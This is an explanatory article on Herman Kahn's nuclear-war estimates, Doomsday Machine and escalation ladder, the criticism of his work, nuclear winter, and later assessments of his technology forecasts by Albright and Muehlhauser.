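# Herman Kahn's legacy in existential risk studies and AI risk reasoning

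## What Kahn did: estimating the effects of nuclear war, 1960–1983

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist and military strategist who tried to estimate what a nuclear war would do, how one might start and how a country might recover from it. He joined the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, in 1948, according to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*. His early work there included bomb design, and Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014) repeats the journalist Fred Kaplan's report that Kahn's calculations once occupied all twelve high-speed computers then operating in the United States. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, which grew out of lectures at Princeton, sold 30,000 copies, caused a moral outcry and made him famous. He left RAND in 1961 to co-found the Hudson Institute, a policy research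 organisation. From the mid-1960s he moved towards general forecasting, most visibly in *The Year 2000* (1967), though he kept writing about nuclear war until he died. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* lists him as one model for the title character of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*.

Kahn interests people who study existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) because he was early to face their main difficulty, a lack of past cases to count. Nobody had fought a thermonuclear war, so he calculated what he could from physical data and used hypothetical scenarios for the rest. Writers on AI strategy have since taken an interest in both methods.

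### Estimating the dead

By the late 1950s many people assumed that a nuclear war would end humanity, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Kahn replied that "disasters come in very different sizes," a phrase the Hoover Institution quotes in a note on his book. He combined the government's test data on blast, heat and radiation with data on what buildings and bodies can withstand, and worked through many possible attacks.

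The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959), the record of hearings at which Kahn testified, shows the kind of data behind such estimates. Frank Shelton, a Defense Department weapons expert, told the committee that a one-megaton bomb, equal to a million tons of TNT, would flatten brick apartment houses out to about three miles. A ten-megaton bomb would do so out to seven miles, little more than double the distance for ten times the energy. The larger bomb could also blister bare skin 25 miles away, but anything opaque between a person and the explosion would remove most of that danger. Its fallout could give unshielded people a lethal dose over some 1,500 square miles.

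So the number of dead depends heavily on where the bombs fall and how well people are protected. Civil defence improves that protection through shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and other measures that help a population survive and recover. In a passage of *On Thermonuclear War* that appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Its only 20 million killed …* (2004), Kahn estimates that military and civil measures together might hold American casualties to between 2 and 20 million instead of 50 to 100 million. He adds that the Soviet Union might feel it had an almost free hand at the higher figure, but would have to be careful at the lower one. He wanted shelters both to save lives and to make American threats believable.

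### Deaths and years of recovery

In the book's most notorious table, headed "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states," Kahn paired numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to regain its prewar level.

| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

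The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row describes the death of nearly nine in ten. Kahn argued that the rows differ, and that a government which lumps them together as "the end" has no reason to work for a better outcome. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a post on a strongly pro-nuclear blog, reads the hundredfold spread in recovery times as an argument for keeping any war away from cities. That is a fair reading, though Kahn also used the spread to argue for shelters.

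Kahn based the recovery times on a simple model that divided the country into its cities and everything else, and assumed that the surviving countryside would rebuild the cities through compound growth. His main evidence was the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium for the Hudson Institute, Wohlstetter (2010) summarises this evidence by saying that the Soviets lost a third of their wealth and rebuilt in six years.

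That recovery implies growth of about 7% a year. At that rate, an economy reduced to a third of its old size needs about 16 years to return to it, and one reduced to a tenth needs about 34. At half that rate, they need about 32 and 67 years. An economy growing at 7% would expand almost 900-fold in a century, so the bottom row of Kahn's table must assume much slower growth as well as more destruction. How fast survivors could rebuild is therefore at least as important as how much the bombs destroy, and physics is much less useful for estimating it. The Soviet case is also an easy test of a country's ability to recover, because the German occupation covered an area with about 40% of the country's people and industry and left a working state in charge of the rest.

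Kahn told Congress in 1959 that the estimates held only under particular conditions. A war lasting decades, for example, would delay recovery. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the congressional Office of Technology Assessment gave no single recovery time for a large attack. It thought that even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances, but that they would be disproportionately rural and lack some key skills. Recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves, as Kahn's model assumes they would.

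He also assumed that people would accept standards they would refuse in peacetime. Radioactive strontium from fallout collects in growing bones. The blog reports that, by one common calculation, the legal limit would have kept American farmland out of use for decades after fairly modest contamination. Kahn told the committee that this calculation exaggerated the problem about a hundredfold. Then, as was typical of him, he treated a seemingly absolute limit as a question of who should bear how much risk. He proposed giving the cleanest food to children and pregnant women and the rest to adults, whose bones absorb much less strontium.

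Kahn knew his figures could look more certain than they were. He said, in passages that Wohlstetter reproduces, that people rightly distrust such calculations, but that analysis without numbers is no less misleading and that people need numbers to convey even a hunch accurately. He pointed to his own frequent use of "might" and "about." He also warned that nobody could accurately calculate the odds of extreme variations in how an attack would go. The table, however, has one number per row and no ranges.

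### The Doomsday Machine

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) divides deterrence into three types by the act being deterred. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses the threat of strategic attack to deter extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe. Type III deters smaller aggression through limited, tit-for-tat responses.

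Kahn thought the popular view that nuclear war was too horrible for anyone to start gave some protection against direct attack but very little against anything else. In a magazine extract from that paper, he gave the example of the Soviets slowly increasing pressure on Berlin. American negotiators would hint at violence but be afraid to make a specific threat, because no such threat would be believable from a country that could not survive the retaliation. Such a country, he wrote, had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty guaranteed by almost 200 million American hostages.

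Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to push the popular view to its limit. In the abridged chapter that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposes that for about $10 billion someone could build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its owner buries it thousands of feet underground and connects it to a computer that monitors hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the machine goes off.

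Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable (the response follows without fail), persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first three, since nobody can bluff it, plead with it or hope to disarm it in time. At $10 billion, it is also cheap compared with the possible defence budget of $100 billion a year that Kahn was discussing. He is more guarded about accidents, and sets aside coding errors as "an important technical consideration." With that exception, the machine looks like the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

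Kahn argued that the machine fails on control. It makes deterrence as likely to work as possible, but deterrence could still fail, and such a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Having a person decide whether to trigger it would not solve the problem, because no government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He thought most leaders would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender.

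Extending the Doomsday Machine to lesser offences makes matters worse. Kahn imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" that would enforce a published criminal code for the Soviets by ending the world after any violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own, and each code would presumably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

Kahn's real target was a third device, the "Homicide Pact Machine," under which an attack automatically leads to the destruction of both countries. This is close to what strategists later called mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. Kahn thought the Homicide Pact Machine had many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in milder form, and was more dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Times Higher Education is right that the Doomsday Machine is the ultimate extension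 of MAD's logic. It also says that Kahn was comfortable with MAD as a policy, but he attacks that policy in the chapter.

Kahn was confident that neither superpower would build the machine, mainly because both had too much to lose. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later recalled how sure Kahn had been in 1961 that no such system existed. Kahn was less sure about the rest of the world, where he expected states to become rich and skilled enough for advanced weapons while remaining "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all."

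### Scenarios and the escalation ladder

A scenario, in Kahn's sense, is a step-by-step account of how events might unfold, written to test plans and not necessarily to predict. He sorted the ways a war could begin into accident, miscalculation, deliberate attack and provocation by a third party, each of which calls for different precautions. He also presented scenarios to live audiences, asking in one case what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York and nothing else. Kahn recalled that in 1960 most audiences would have chosen a massive response without even contacting Moscow. By 1965, the overwhelming majority said the president should use the hotline to Moscow. These are a lecturer's impressions, not survey results, but they illustrate the purpose of the exercise, which was to help people notice options they had overlooked.

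Kahn did this more systematically with the escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), which lists 44 steps from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war. Rung 1 is an "ostensible crisis," in which one side hints that things could get serious. At rung 9, "dramatic military confrontations," armed forces face each other directly. At rung 21, an "exemplary" local nuclear war, a few weapons are used largely to send a message. Rung 44 is "spasm or insensate war," in which each side fires whatever it has.

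The long middle of the ladder is the most interesting part. Kahn wanted to show that many paths lead from a small crisis to total war and that nobody has to follow any of them to the end. In a 1968 foreword that *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* quotes at length, he denied that the ladder could predict events and said it described "a range of possibilities." He argued that leaders needed to know that range beforehand because a crisis leaves little time to devise options. He cited President Kennedy, who said he could not have worked out the Cuban blockade without six days of secret preparation.

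Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest on his escalation ladder, and he feared that two or three uses would erase it permanently. According to a Rising Powers Initiative summary of his late views, he supported a policy of no first use and said he had done so for more than twenty years. This fits poorly with his wish in 1965 for some "credible first-strike capability," although he expected that capability to exert pressure in a crisis without anyone using it.

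In the 1968 foreword, Kahn criticized how American leaders were using escalation in Vietnam. He wrote that they seemed to be following a recipe that was easy to figure out, and he thought it a serious error to look as though "one has read a book." He also wrote that their gradual increases in force taught North Vietnam how much it could bear.

### The case for thinking about it

Much of the criticism of *On Thermonuclear War* held that nobody should have written such a book. Kahn (1962) begins his answer in *In Defense of Thinking*, the opening of his next book, with forced prostitution in Victorian England, then known as white slavery. He says it lasted longer there than on the Continent partly because respectable people could not discuss it, which kept the public from acting and left girls too ignorant to protect themselves. He also gives the example of patients who go without treatment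 because they cannot bear to think about a disease. Thermonuclear war may be unthinkable, immoral or insane, he writes, "but it is not impossible," whether or not people are willing to look at it.

He then answers objections to such work. Some critics said it makes people callous, and he replies that nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation. Others said that calculation is useless when leaders may be irrational. Kahn replies that an engineer can design a safety system for an asylum by taking the inmates' irrationality into account. Still others wanted the analysis kept secret. He argues that a democracy's citizens have to settle what its experts dispute, but he is less certain here: "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong."

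The argument shows only that a danger does not go away because people avoid the subject, and that avoidance can do harm where action could reduce the danger. That is enough to reject a blanket ban on studying nuclear war, but it does not establish the claim in Kahn's obituary, TIME's *Thinker of the Unthinkable*, that treating nuclear war as unthinkable made it more probable. Kahn allows in the essay that some evils may shrink if people leave them alone, and that it is often better not to think about something bad if thinking about it will not improve it. His rule is conditional: "when our reluctance to consider danger brings danger nearer, repression has gone too far." Whether nuclear war meets that condition is a question of fact that the Victorian comparison cannot answer.

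The comparison isn't evidence of the quality of the thinking either. By Kahn's account, white slavery was going on at the time, and anyone willing to look could have found out about it. Surgeons see whether their patients live, but an analyst of thermonuclear war has no such outcomes to correct his estimates, so a reader can accept every word of the essay and still doubt the recovery table. Kahn partly invites this doubt when he complains that his critics seldom bothered with the weaknesses in his methods.

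The essay also leaves open whether planning for a war could help cause it. In the 1968 foreword, Kahn wrote that he had "once rejected" this worry as a kind of superstition, which suggests he had come to see some merit in it. In a footnote there, he also suggested that war games among senior officials may have contributed to the gradual escalation in Vietnam, because American players tended to increase the violence in small steps.

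## The criticism of his nuclear work, from 1961 to the histories written after the Cold War

Kahn's critics made two main charges, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that he made mass death seem normal, which some critics thought callous and others dangerous. The second is that he trusted his models far too much, given that nobody had data on the kind of war they described.

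### Jokes and happy survivors

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed *On Thermonuclear War* for the magazine in 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn existed, since no one could think or write like that. Kahn, who weighed about 300 pounds, joked that he had responded by gaining another ten, according to Edmund Levin's *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), which also quotes the review.

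Kahn gave Newman plenty to criticize. He wrote that, with adequate preparations, most survivors of a nuclear war and their descendants could lead "normal and happy lives." He imagined a president objecting that war would destroy almost all American cities, and an adviser replying that "we've built some spares." In *Clown Prince of Nuclear War*, published in The American Conservative, James Pinkerton recalls that Kahn, discussing mutations, suggested parents might "learn to love two-headed children twice as much."

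Some of the jokes had a point. At one briefing, Kahn proposed making command of the American nuclear bomber force hereditary and giving it to a general who was certain to hit the Soviets hard. The general's assistant, whose job would also be hereditary, would shoot him when war broke out. The joke illustrates a real problem in deterrence, which is that a country wants its enemy to expect massive retaliation but may be better off not carrying it out. In another passage, a man tells a vomiting companion to get back to work because he has received only ten roentgens, a dose far too low to cause radiation sickness. The New York Review of Books, reviewing *On Escalation* in 1965, took this for unintentional humour. But Kahn wanted to give people personal radiation meters because, as *How to Think the Unthinkable* (Books & Culture, 2005) reports, he expected vomiting to spread through a group and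 convince healthy people that they were ill. The joke about two-headed children is harder to defend because it explains nothing.

In 1962 Kahn explained why he joked, in a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces. He said humour could shake people out of conventional assumptions and hold their attention through briefings that might last three days. It also relieved the grimness, and "people in a state of horror are not good analysts." He asked analysts for a "disciplined empathy," because he thought nobody could study such problems deeply while feeling the tragedy at every moment. This is a good defence of joking in a briefing room, but it is less convincing for a book written for the general public.

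Kahn's promise of happy lives is a forecast, so the moral charge against it depends partly on whether he had good grounds for it. If he did, he was no more callous than a doctor telling a badly injured patient that he will probably recover; otherwise, he was giving false comfort about the worst disaster his readers could imagine.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) did much to shape Kahn's public image. In the film, an insane American commander sends nuclear bombers against the Soviet Union, one of them gets through, and its attack sets off a Doomsday Machine. Kubrick had met Kahn and took the machine and some of the dialogue from Kahn's book. According to Levin, Kahn liked the film and joked to Kubrick that he was owed a royalty. Kubrick used the machine to make much the same argument against automatic retaliation as Kahn had.

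Accounts differ on what Kubrick thought of Kahn. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* takes the film's "BLAND Corporation," a parody of RAND, as a sign that Kubrick was no fan. Levin reports that the two men got on well. He is also convinced by the view of Kahn's biographer, Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, that Kubrick copied Kahn's style of humour more than he satirised it.

Ghamari-Tabrizi's *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005) criticizes both Kahn and his critics. She thinks the fiercest critics slandered him, and likens their outrage to the earlier campaign against horror comics. But she also calls it folly for Kahn to have played down the scientific uncertainties, and worse than folly to "sweep aside the morality" of a war that would kill millions of innocent people. Levin calls this verdict unfair. He points out that Kahn wrote of "chilling uncertainties," told policymakers they could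 never comfortably go to war based on his speculations, and wanted above all to make war less likely and less deadly.

Kahn did raise moral questions. He thought that threatening every Soviet citizen with death was far too destructive, and he opposed endangering neutral countries because most of the world's people felt that the world was theirs too, even though the quarrel was not. But these remarks are about limiting a war. Neither they nor Levin's point about Kahn's good intentions settles whether a government may fight a war at all when it expects to kill millions of civilians.

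### Did such talk make war likelier?

In its 1965 review, The New York Review of Books also claimed that Kahn was making nuclear war seem ordinary, and that people rightly feared this would make it more likely. For most people, the reviewer wrote, "its unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability." The reviewer suspected that the public had already stopped finding nuclear war unthinkable, and asked who would be shocked if the president used small atomic bombs in Vietnam the next day. But no president used nuclear weapons there, and the story that ends the review suggests that public opinion was still a restraint. When a reporter asked Kahn why the United States did not use its enormous power in Vietnam, he answered, "public opinion."

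Kahn had some sympathy with the worry. He accepted that the more both sides believed in nuclear bargaining, the more likely they might be to try it and lose control. But he answered that nations would escalate anyway and so had better know the risks. The reviewer thought this answer was "not such a bad one," but it assumes that this knowledge prevents more disasters than it encourages, which is the point in dispute.

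The evidence on either side is mostly anecdotal. If Kahn made nuclear war seem ordinary, his readers should have become more relaxed about it, and some clearly did not. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes the critic Norman Podhoretz, who said he would recommend Kahn long before the pacifists to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror offered no security. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) notes that the writer Ralph Lapp even classified Kahn as a "disarmamentor." Norman Thomas, a veteran socialist who wanted near-total disarmament, thought people who shared his view should pay attention to Kahn.

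Kahn's lecture audiences became more restrained between 1960 and 1965, which he credited to serious and fictional discussion of nuclear war. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have had the same effect by itself. The crisis may also have changed Kahn's thinking. According to Prospect, he wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, and began to treat it as something leaders might manage only after the crisis.

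Officials' attitudes also matter more than those of readers and audiences, because officials are closer to the decision to start a war. Pinkerton writes that Kahn never came close to real power, but he blames later practitioners of the same abstract theorising for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. For Iraq, he relies heavily on the resemblance between Kahn's style and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "unknown unknowns." Both wars were conventional, and Kahn criticised how American leaders escalated in Vietnam, so neither war is good evidence that studying nuclear war helps to cause it.

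The opposite worry is that people will stop thinking about nuclear weapons while the weapons still exist. Jack Harris, the vice-chairman of British Pugwash, part of a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, raised it in his Times Higher Education review of the biography. Thousands of warheads remained in 2005, he wrote, many of them on hair-trigger alert, but the subject had hardly come up in that year's British election. "Perhaps we need another Herman Kahn to shake our complacency," he wrote. This is striking praise from someone in a disarmament movement, but Harris offers no more evidence that alarming detail makes people careful than the 1965 reviewer offered that it makes them reckless. It could make the public more cautious and also make military planners more willing to use nuclear weapons.

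### Numbers without data

The political scientist Philip Green made the charge of overconfidence in detail in 1964. His *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* examined the 1958 RAND study of civil defence on which Kahn had built much of his argument. Green noted that Kahn put the deaths from a "likely" attack at anything from 2 million to 90 million, with no apparent principle for choosing one figure over another and almost no references, so nobody else could repeat the analysis.

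A wide range is reasonable in itself, since Kahn's point was that the toll would depend on the targets and the shelters. Green's stronger objection is that readers could not see why Kahn had chosen his figures, so they could not judge how much a low estimate depended on hopeful assumptions about civil defence. Alan Shuttleworth mocked those assumptions in New Left Review by remarking that if everyone moved to the moon, a nuclear war on earth would cause very few casualties. Kahn's actual proposals included underground factories and caverns for the people of New York, and Ghamari-Tabrizi, like the critics, finds them far-fetched.

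Green found his most damaging evidence in Kahn's own *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn wrote there that the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or the likely casualties "if they occurred by themselves." He then admitted that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study," and that anyone would have doubts if everything happened together, as it would in a war. The people needed to repair a railway, for example, might be dead, sick or sheltering from fallout, and without the railway there might be no way to bring in food or replacements.

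Levin admires Kahn for exposing gaps like this one, and Kahn was honest to print it. But he did not change his estimates to account for it, and his recovery table does not mention interactions. Green exaggerates when he says that most of Kahn's factors and ratios were figments of his imagination, because the data on blast and heat came from bomb tests. Green's description is much closer to the truth for the recovery times.

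### What the Soviets were planning

Other critics challenged Kahn's assumptions about how leaders would behave. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who wrote on game theory, criticized *On Escalation* in *Chicken a la Kahn* (1965). The title refers to Kahn's comparison of escalation to the game of chicken, in which each player takes risks to make the other give way. The National War College, which trains senior American officers, reprinted the essay for its courses that September.

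Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Green names Rapoport among the writers who had shown how poorly it justifies any particular national policy. An analyst first has to put a number on how much each government values each outcome. Even then, there is usually no single rational solution when both sides can gain or lose together. This criticism weakens Kahn's work less than that of more mathematical strategists, since he relied on rational behaviour only loosely, though his escalation ladder still describes leaders who stop at each rung and consider the next.

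Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center who worked on reducing nuclear dangers, called the Cold War literature on escalation "deeply flawed" in a 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk. He argued that people might not choose rationally once someone had used a nuclear weapon, and that the theorists had wrongly assumed the Soviets would respect the rungs of the escalation ladder. But he admired Kahn's list of eight factors that govern escalation, such as the precedents broken and the damage done, and challenged anyone who mocked Kahn to write a better one.

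Keith Payne sets out evidence for this in *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence*. After 1991, scholars gained access to Soviet archives and interviewed former officials. They found plans for very early and very heavy nuclear and chemical strikes across Western Europe if war broke out. NATO had hoped to bargain through limited steps, but these plans went far beyond the "exemplary" nuclear war on rung 21 of Kahn's ladder. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, discusses Payne's book at length in *'People, ideas, machines' II*.

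Payne's explanation doesn't require anyone to panic. He distinguishes rational leaders, who choose means that suit their goals, from reasonable ones, whose goals and values an observer finds sensible. Soviet leaders could be rational and still act in ways that Washington thought no sane person would. American officials tended to assume that a rational enemy would be afraid to attack, and to call any enemy who was not afraid irrational, which made the theory impossible to refute. In September 1962, for instance, the CIA predicted that the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba, since that would be out of character, but within a month photographs showed that they had.

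This criticism applies only partly to Kahn. Cummings's main target among the theorists is Thomas Schelling, an economist who suggested predicting other people's behaviour by asking what you would do in their place. The doctrine Cummings criticises also held that both sides were safer if neither could defend itself, whereas Kahn spent years arguing for shelters. He warned against planning only for the attacks that Americans would find convenient, and against "imputing to others our own sense of legality and restraint."

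But in 1965 Kahn also thought that governments would probably be extremely cautious after a first nuclear exchange, provided they had reliable control of their forces and understood the tactics of controlled response. The Soviet plans suggest that the second condition did not hold. Soviet leaders might have ignored their plans in a crisis, but it would have been rash to count on that.

Defenders can reply that Kahn offered the ladder as a list of options, not a prediction. A 2022 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review makes roughly this argument. It grants that much escalation theory is untested but finds it useful for the war in Ukraine once adapted to modern conditions. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* uses the same war to show a weakness in the list. The United States increased its military aid to Ukraine while promising not to send troops, which looks like a step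 up and a step down at once. Such cases don't invalidate a list of options, but a leader who uses the list to send a message still needs the enemy to read that message correctly.

### Nuclear winter and the recovery table

Kahn's estimates also left out nuclear winter, which nobody had yet proposed. Studying the effects he knew about more carefully would not have added it to his table. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues introduced the hypothesis in 1983, a few months after Kahn died in July. It holds that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would cause global cooling and crop failure. According to a New York Review of Books review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the smoke would darken the upper atmosphere for years and lead to worldwide famine.

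In one row of his table, Kahn paired 20 million American dead with ten years to recovery. That many deaths would leave about 160 million survivors. If famine then killed a quarter of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, the death toll would rise to 60 million, which falls between the rows that Kahn paired with 20 and 50 years.

Even that is too optimistic, because Kahn expected the surviving countryside to rebuild the cities, and crop failure would cripple the countryside. At 7% growth a year, recovery from a third of prewar output takes 16 years. If failed harvests delay the start of growth by five years, it takes 21. If output also shrinks to a fifth of the prewar level during the delay, it takes about 29. The figures for the delay and the further loss are invented, but Kahn's model did not allow for either.

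Nuclear winter would also make the number of dead a worse guide to how long recovery would take. If a government evacuated its cities before an attack, far fewer people would die in the explosions, but the cities would still burn and produce smoke. Two wars with the same number of immediate deaths could therefore have very different aftermaths. Fallout shelters would matter less than Kahn thought, and food stores more, but his wish to keep any war away from cities looks even wiser.

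Researchers dispute how severe nuclear winter would be, so it is unclear how far the table needs to change. The severity depends on how much of each city burns, how high the smoke rises and how long it stays there. Sagan's group raised the possibility of human extinction. Ord, a philosopher who studies such risks, thinks extinction unlikely and expects that New Zealand, for example, would survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. Even if he is right, famine could still kill far more people than the bombs.

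The newest danger is not always a real one, either. In 1982, the writer Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make the earth uninhabitable, but the theory behind that claim has not held up. An analyst who updated Kahn's table that year could easily have added ozone loss and still missed the danger from smoke.

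## Existential risk researchers examine his record, 2002–2022

Kahn does not appear in the histories that existential risk researchers have written of their own field, although nuclear winter, the danger missing from his estimates, has a prominent place in them. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, give most of the credit to scientists who helped build the atomic bomb and then tried to warn people about it. Some of these scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, which introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Their manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War talking.

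Beard and Torres (2024) give a similar account in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. They date existential risk studies as a unified field to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paper that gave existential risk its standard definition. They list *Dr. Strangelove* among earlier fiction but do not list Kahn, whose book gave the film its Doomsday Machine. They trace the academic study of the future to a 1901 book by H. G. Wells, although B. Bruce-Briggs, another of Kahn's biographers, called *The Year 2000* "the fundamental text" of futurology.

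Neither history explains the omission, but most of the people they cover warned that a nuclear war might end humanity, while Kahn argued that a country could survive one and recover. Beard and Torres cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between 99% of humanity dying and everyone dying was far greater than the difference between 1% and 99%, because survivors might rebuild. Every row of Kahn's recovery table describes a country that rebuilds, so the table leaves out extinction, the case that matters most on Parfit's view.

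Civil defence also divided them. Beard and Torres write that concerned scientists have often opposed such measures, partly because they might not work and partly because they might weaken the case for removing the danger. Beard and Torres admire this as a campaigning position but think it may be too narrow for assessing and managing risk. They also describe more recent work that divides protection against extinction into prevention, response and resilience. Kahn's shelters and stockpiles would fit easily into that scheme, though they do not make the connection.

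Beard and Bronson argue that researchers will have to "engage in some speculation and modelling" because waiting to observe a global catastrophe would be too harmful. Kahn defended his calculations in much the same way, but Beard and Bronson use nuclear winter as their example. It is a better example in one respect, because Sagan's group published its model in a scientific journal and other researchers could challenge the physics, while Kahn gave his critics much less to check. Still, Beard and Bronson concede that the nuclear winter model looked primitive even in 1983, and that scientists who give the public precise answers about such risks have sometimes been wrong.

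### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Nobody can grade Kahn's estimates of nuclear war, because the war has not happened. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, offers a better test of his judgement. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, so its forecasts are not his alone. It lists 100 technical innovations that the two men called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century.

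For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to independently score every forecast on the list from 1 to 5.

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not yet | It might happen but has not |
| 4 | Oops | Wrong |
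| 5 | What? | As in "What were they thinking?" |

Albright averaged the eight scores and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

The rule is strict. If seven experts marked a forecast "Okay" and the eighth marked it "Not yet," the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. It could pass only if another expert had called it remarkable. The scale also combines whether a thing happened with how impressive it was to foresee it. The experts disagreed most about vague entries, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit," and a split panel makes a pass less likely. The rule therefore probably excluded some of Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts, though it is hard to believe that it excluded half the list.

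The best-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes," and the pervasive use of computers in business. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and multiple uses for lasers also rated well. Two of the four worst forecasts were for human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two were for the use of nuclear explosives in jobs such as mining and excavation, and for cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. Kahn got these last two wrong despite having spent his career on nuclear weapons and defence.

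Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. In every other field, including defence, medicine, aerospace and transport, the figure was 50% or less. The overall success rate therefore overstates how accurate the forecasts in the other fields were. If 15 of the 100 forecasts were about computers and communication, for example, the other 85 must have succeeded only about 39% of the time.

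Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Falling costs let more people learn the technology and improve it, which kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with this pattern. Kahn had no such trend to extend when he estimated how quickly a bombed country would recover, so his success with computers is little reason to trust the recovery table.

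### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

A hit rate of 45% could be very good or very bad, depending on how hard the forecasts were and how confident the forecasters felt. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. He was studying the history of forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to plan for the long term. He wanted to assess their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. For example, a well-calibrated person is right about 90% of the time when they are 90% confident.

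Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each of the 100 innovations, "a responsible opinion can be found" arguing that it was very likely before 2000. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." The simplest interpretation is that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 forecasts to come true. But they may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, which Muehlhauser puts at roughly 65% to 90%. In that case they should have expected roughly 60 to 90 successes.

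Muehlhauser prefers the first interpretation because the book also lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities," which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five." Even money means odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Dividing and multiplying those odds by five gives a range from 1 to 5 to 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the original 100 forecasts must have had a probability above 83%.

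That last step is the weakest. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that the second list was less likely overall, in which case a few of its items could still have been more likely than some on the first. They also wrote "give or take a factor of five", so they probably did not choose their boundaries with much care. This uncertainty affects the estimated size of their error but not Muehlhauser's conclusion that they were overconfident, because 45 successes is well below even the 60 or so that the more generous interpretation implies.

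If Kahn and Wiener did expect 90% or more, they did worse than untrained people usually do in calibration experiments. Muehlhauser cites a review in which such people were right 70% to 80% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. Forecasting technology 33 years ahead is presumably harder. The 100 forecasts were also not independent. If Kahn and Wiener overestimated how fast technology would advance, that one mistake would have made many of the forecasts wrong.

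Muehlhauser also cautions that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline for telling obvious forecasts from bold ones, and that many of the forecasts are too vague to score with confidence. Kahn and Wiener also denied that the book tried to predict "any particular aspect of the future." That denial is reasonable for the book's scenarios, as it was for Kahn's escalation ladder, but much less convincing for a list of innovations they called very likely.

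### What old forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence elsewhere but mostly failed to find it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that the few systematic studies he found, including Albright's, all had serious limitations. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and some predictions were vague. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even precise predictions can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since those who ran even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the forecasts afterward.

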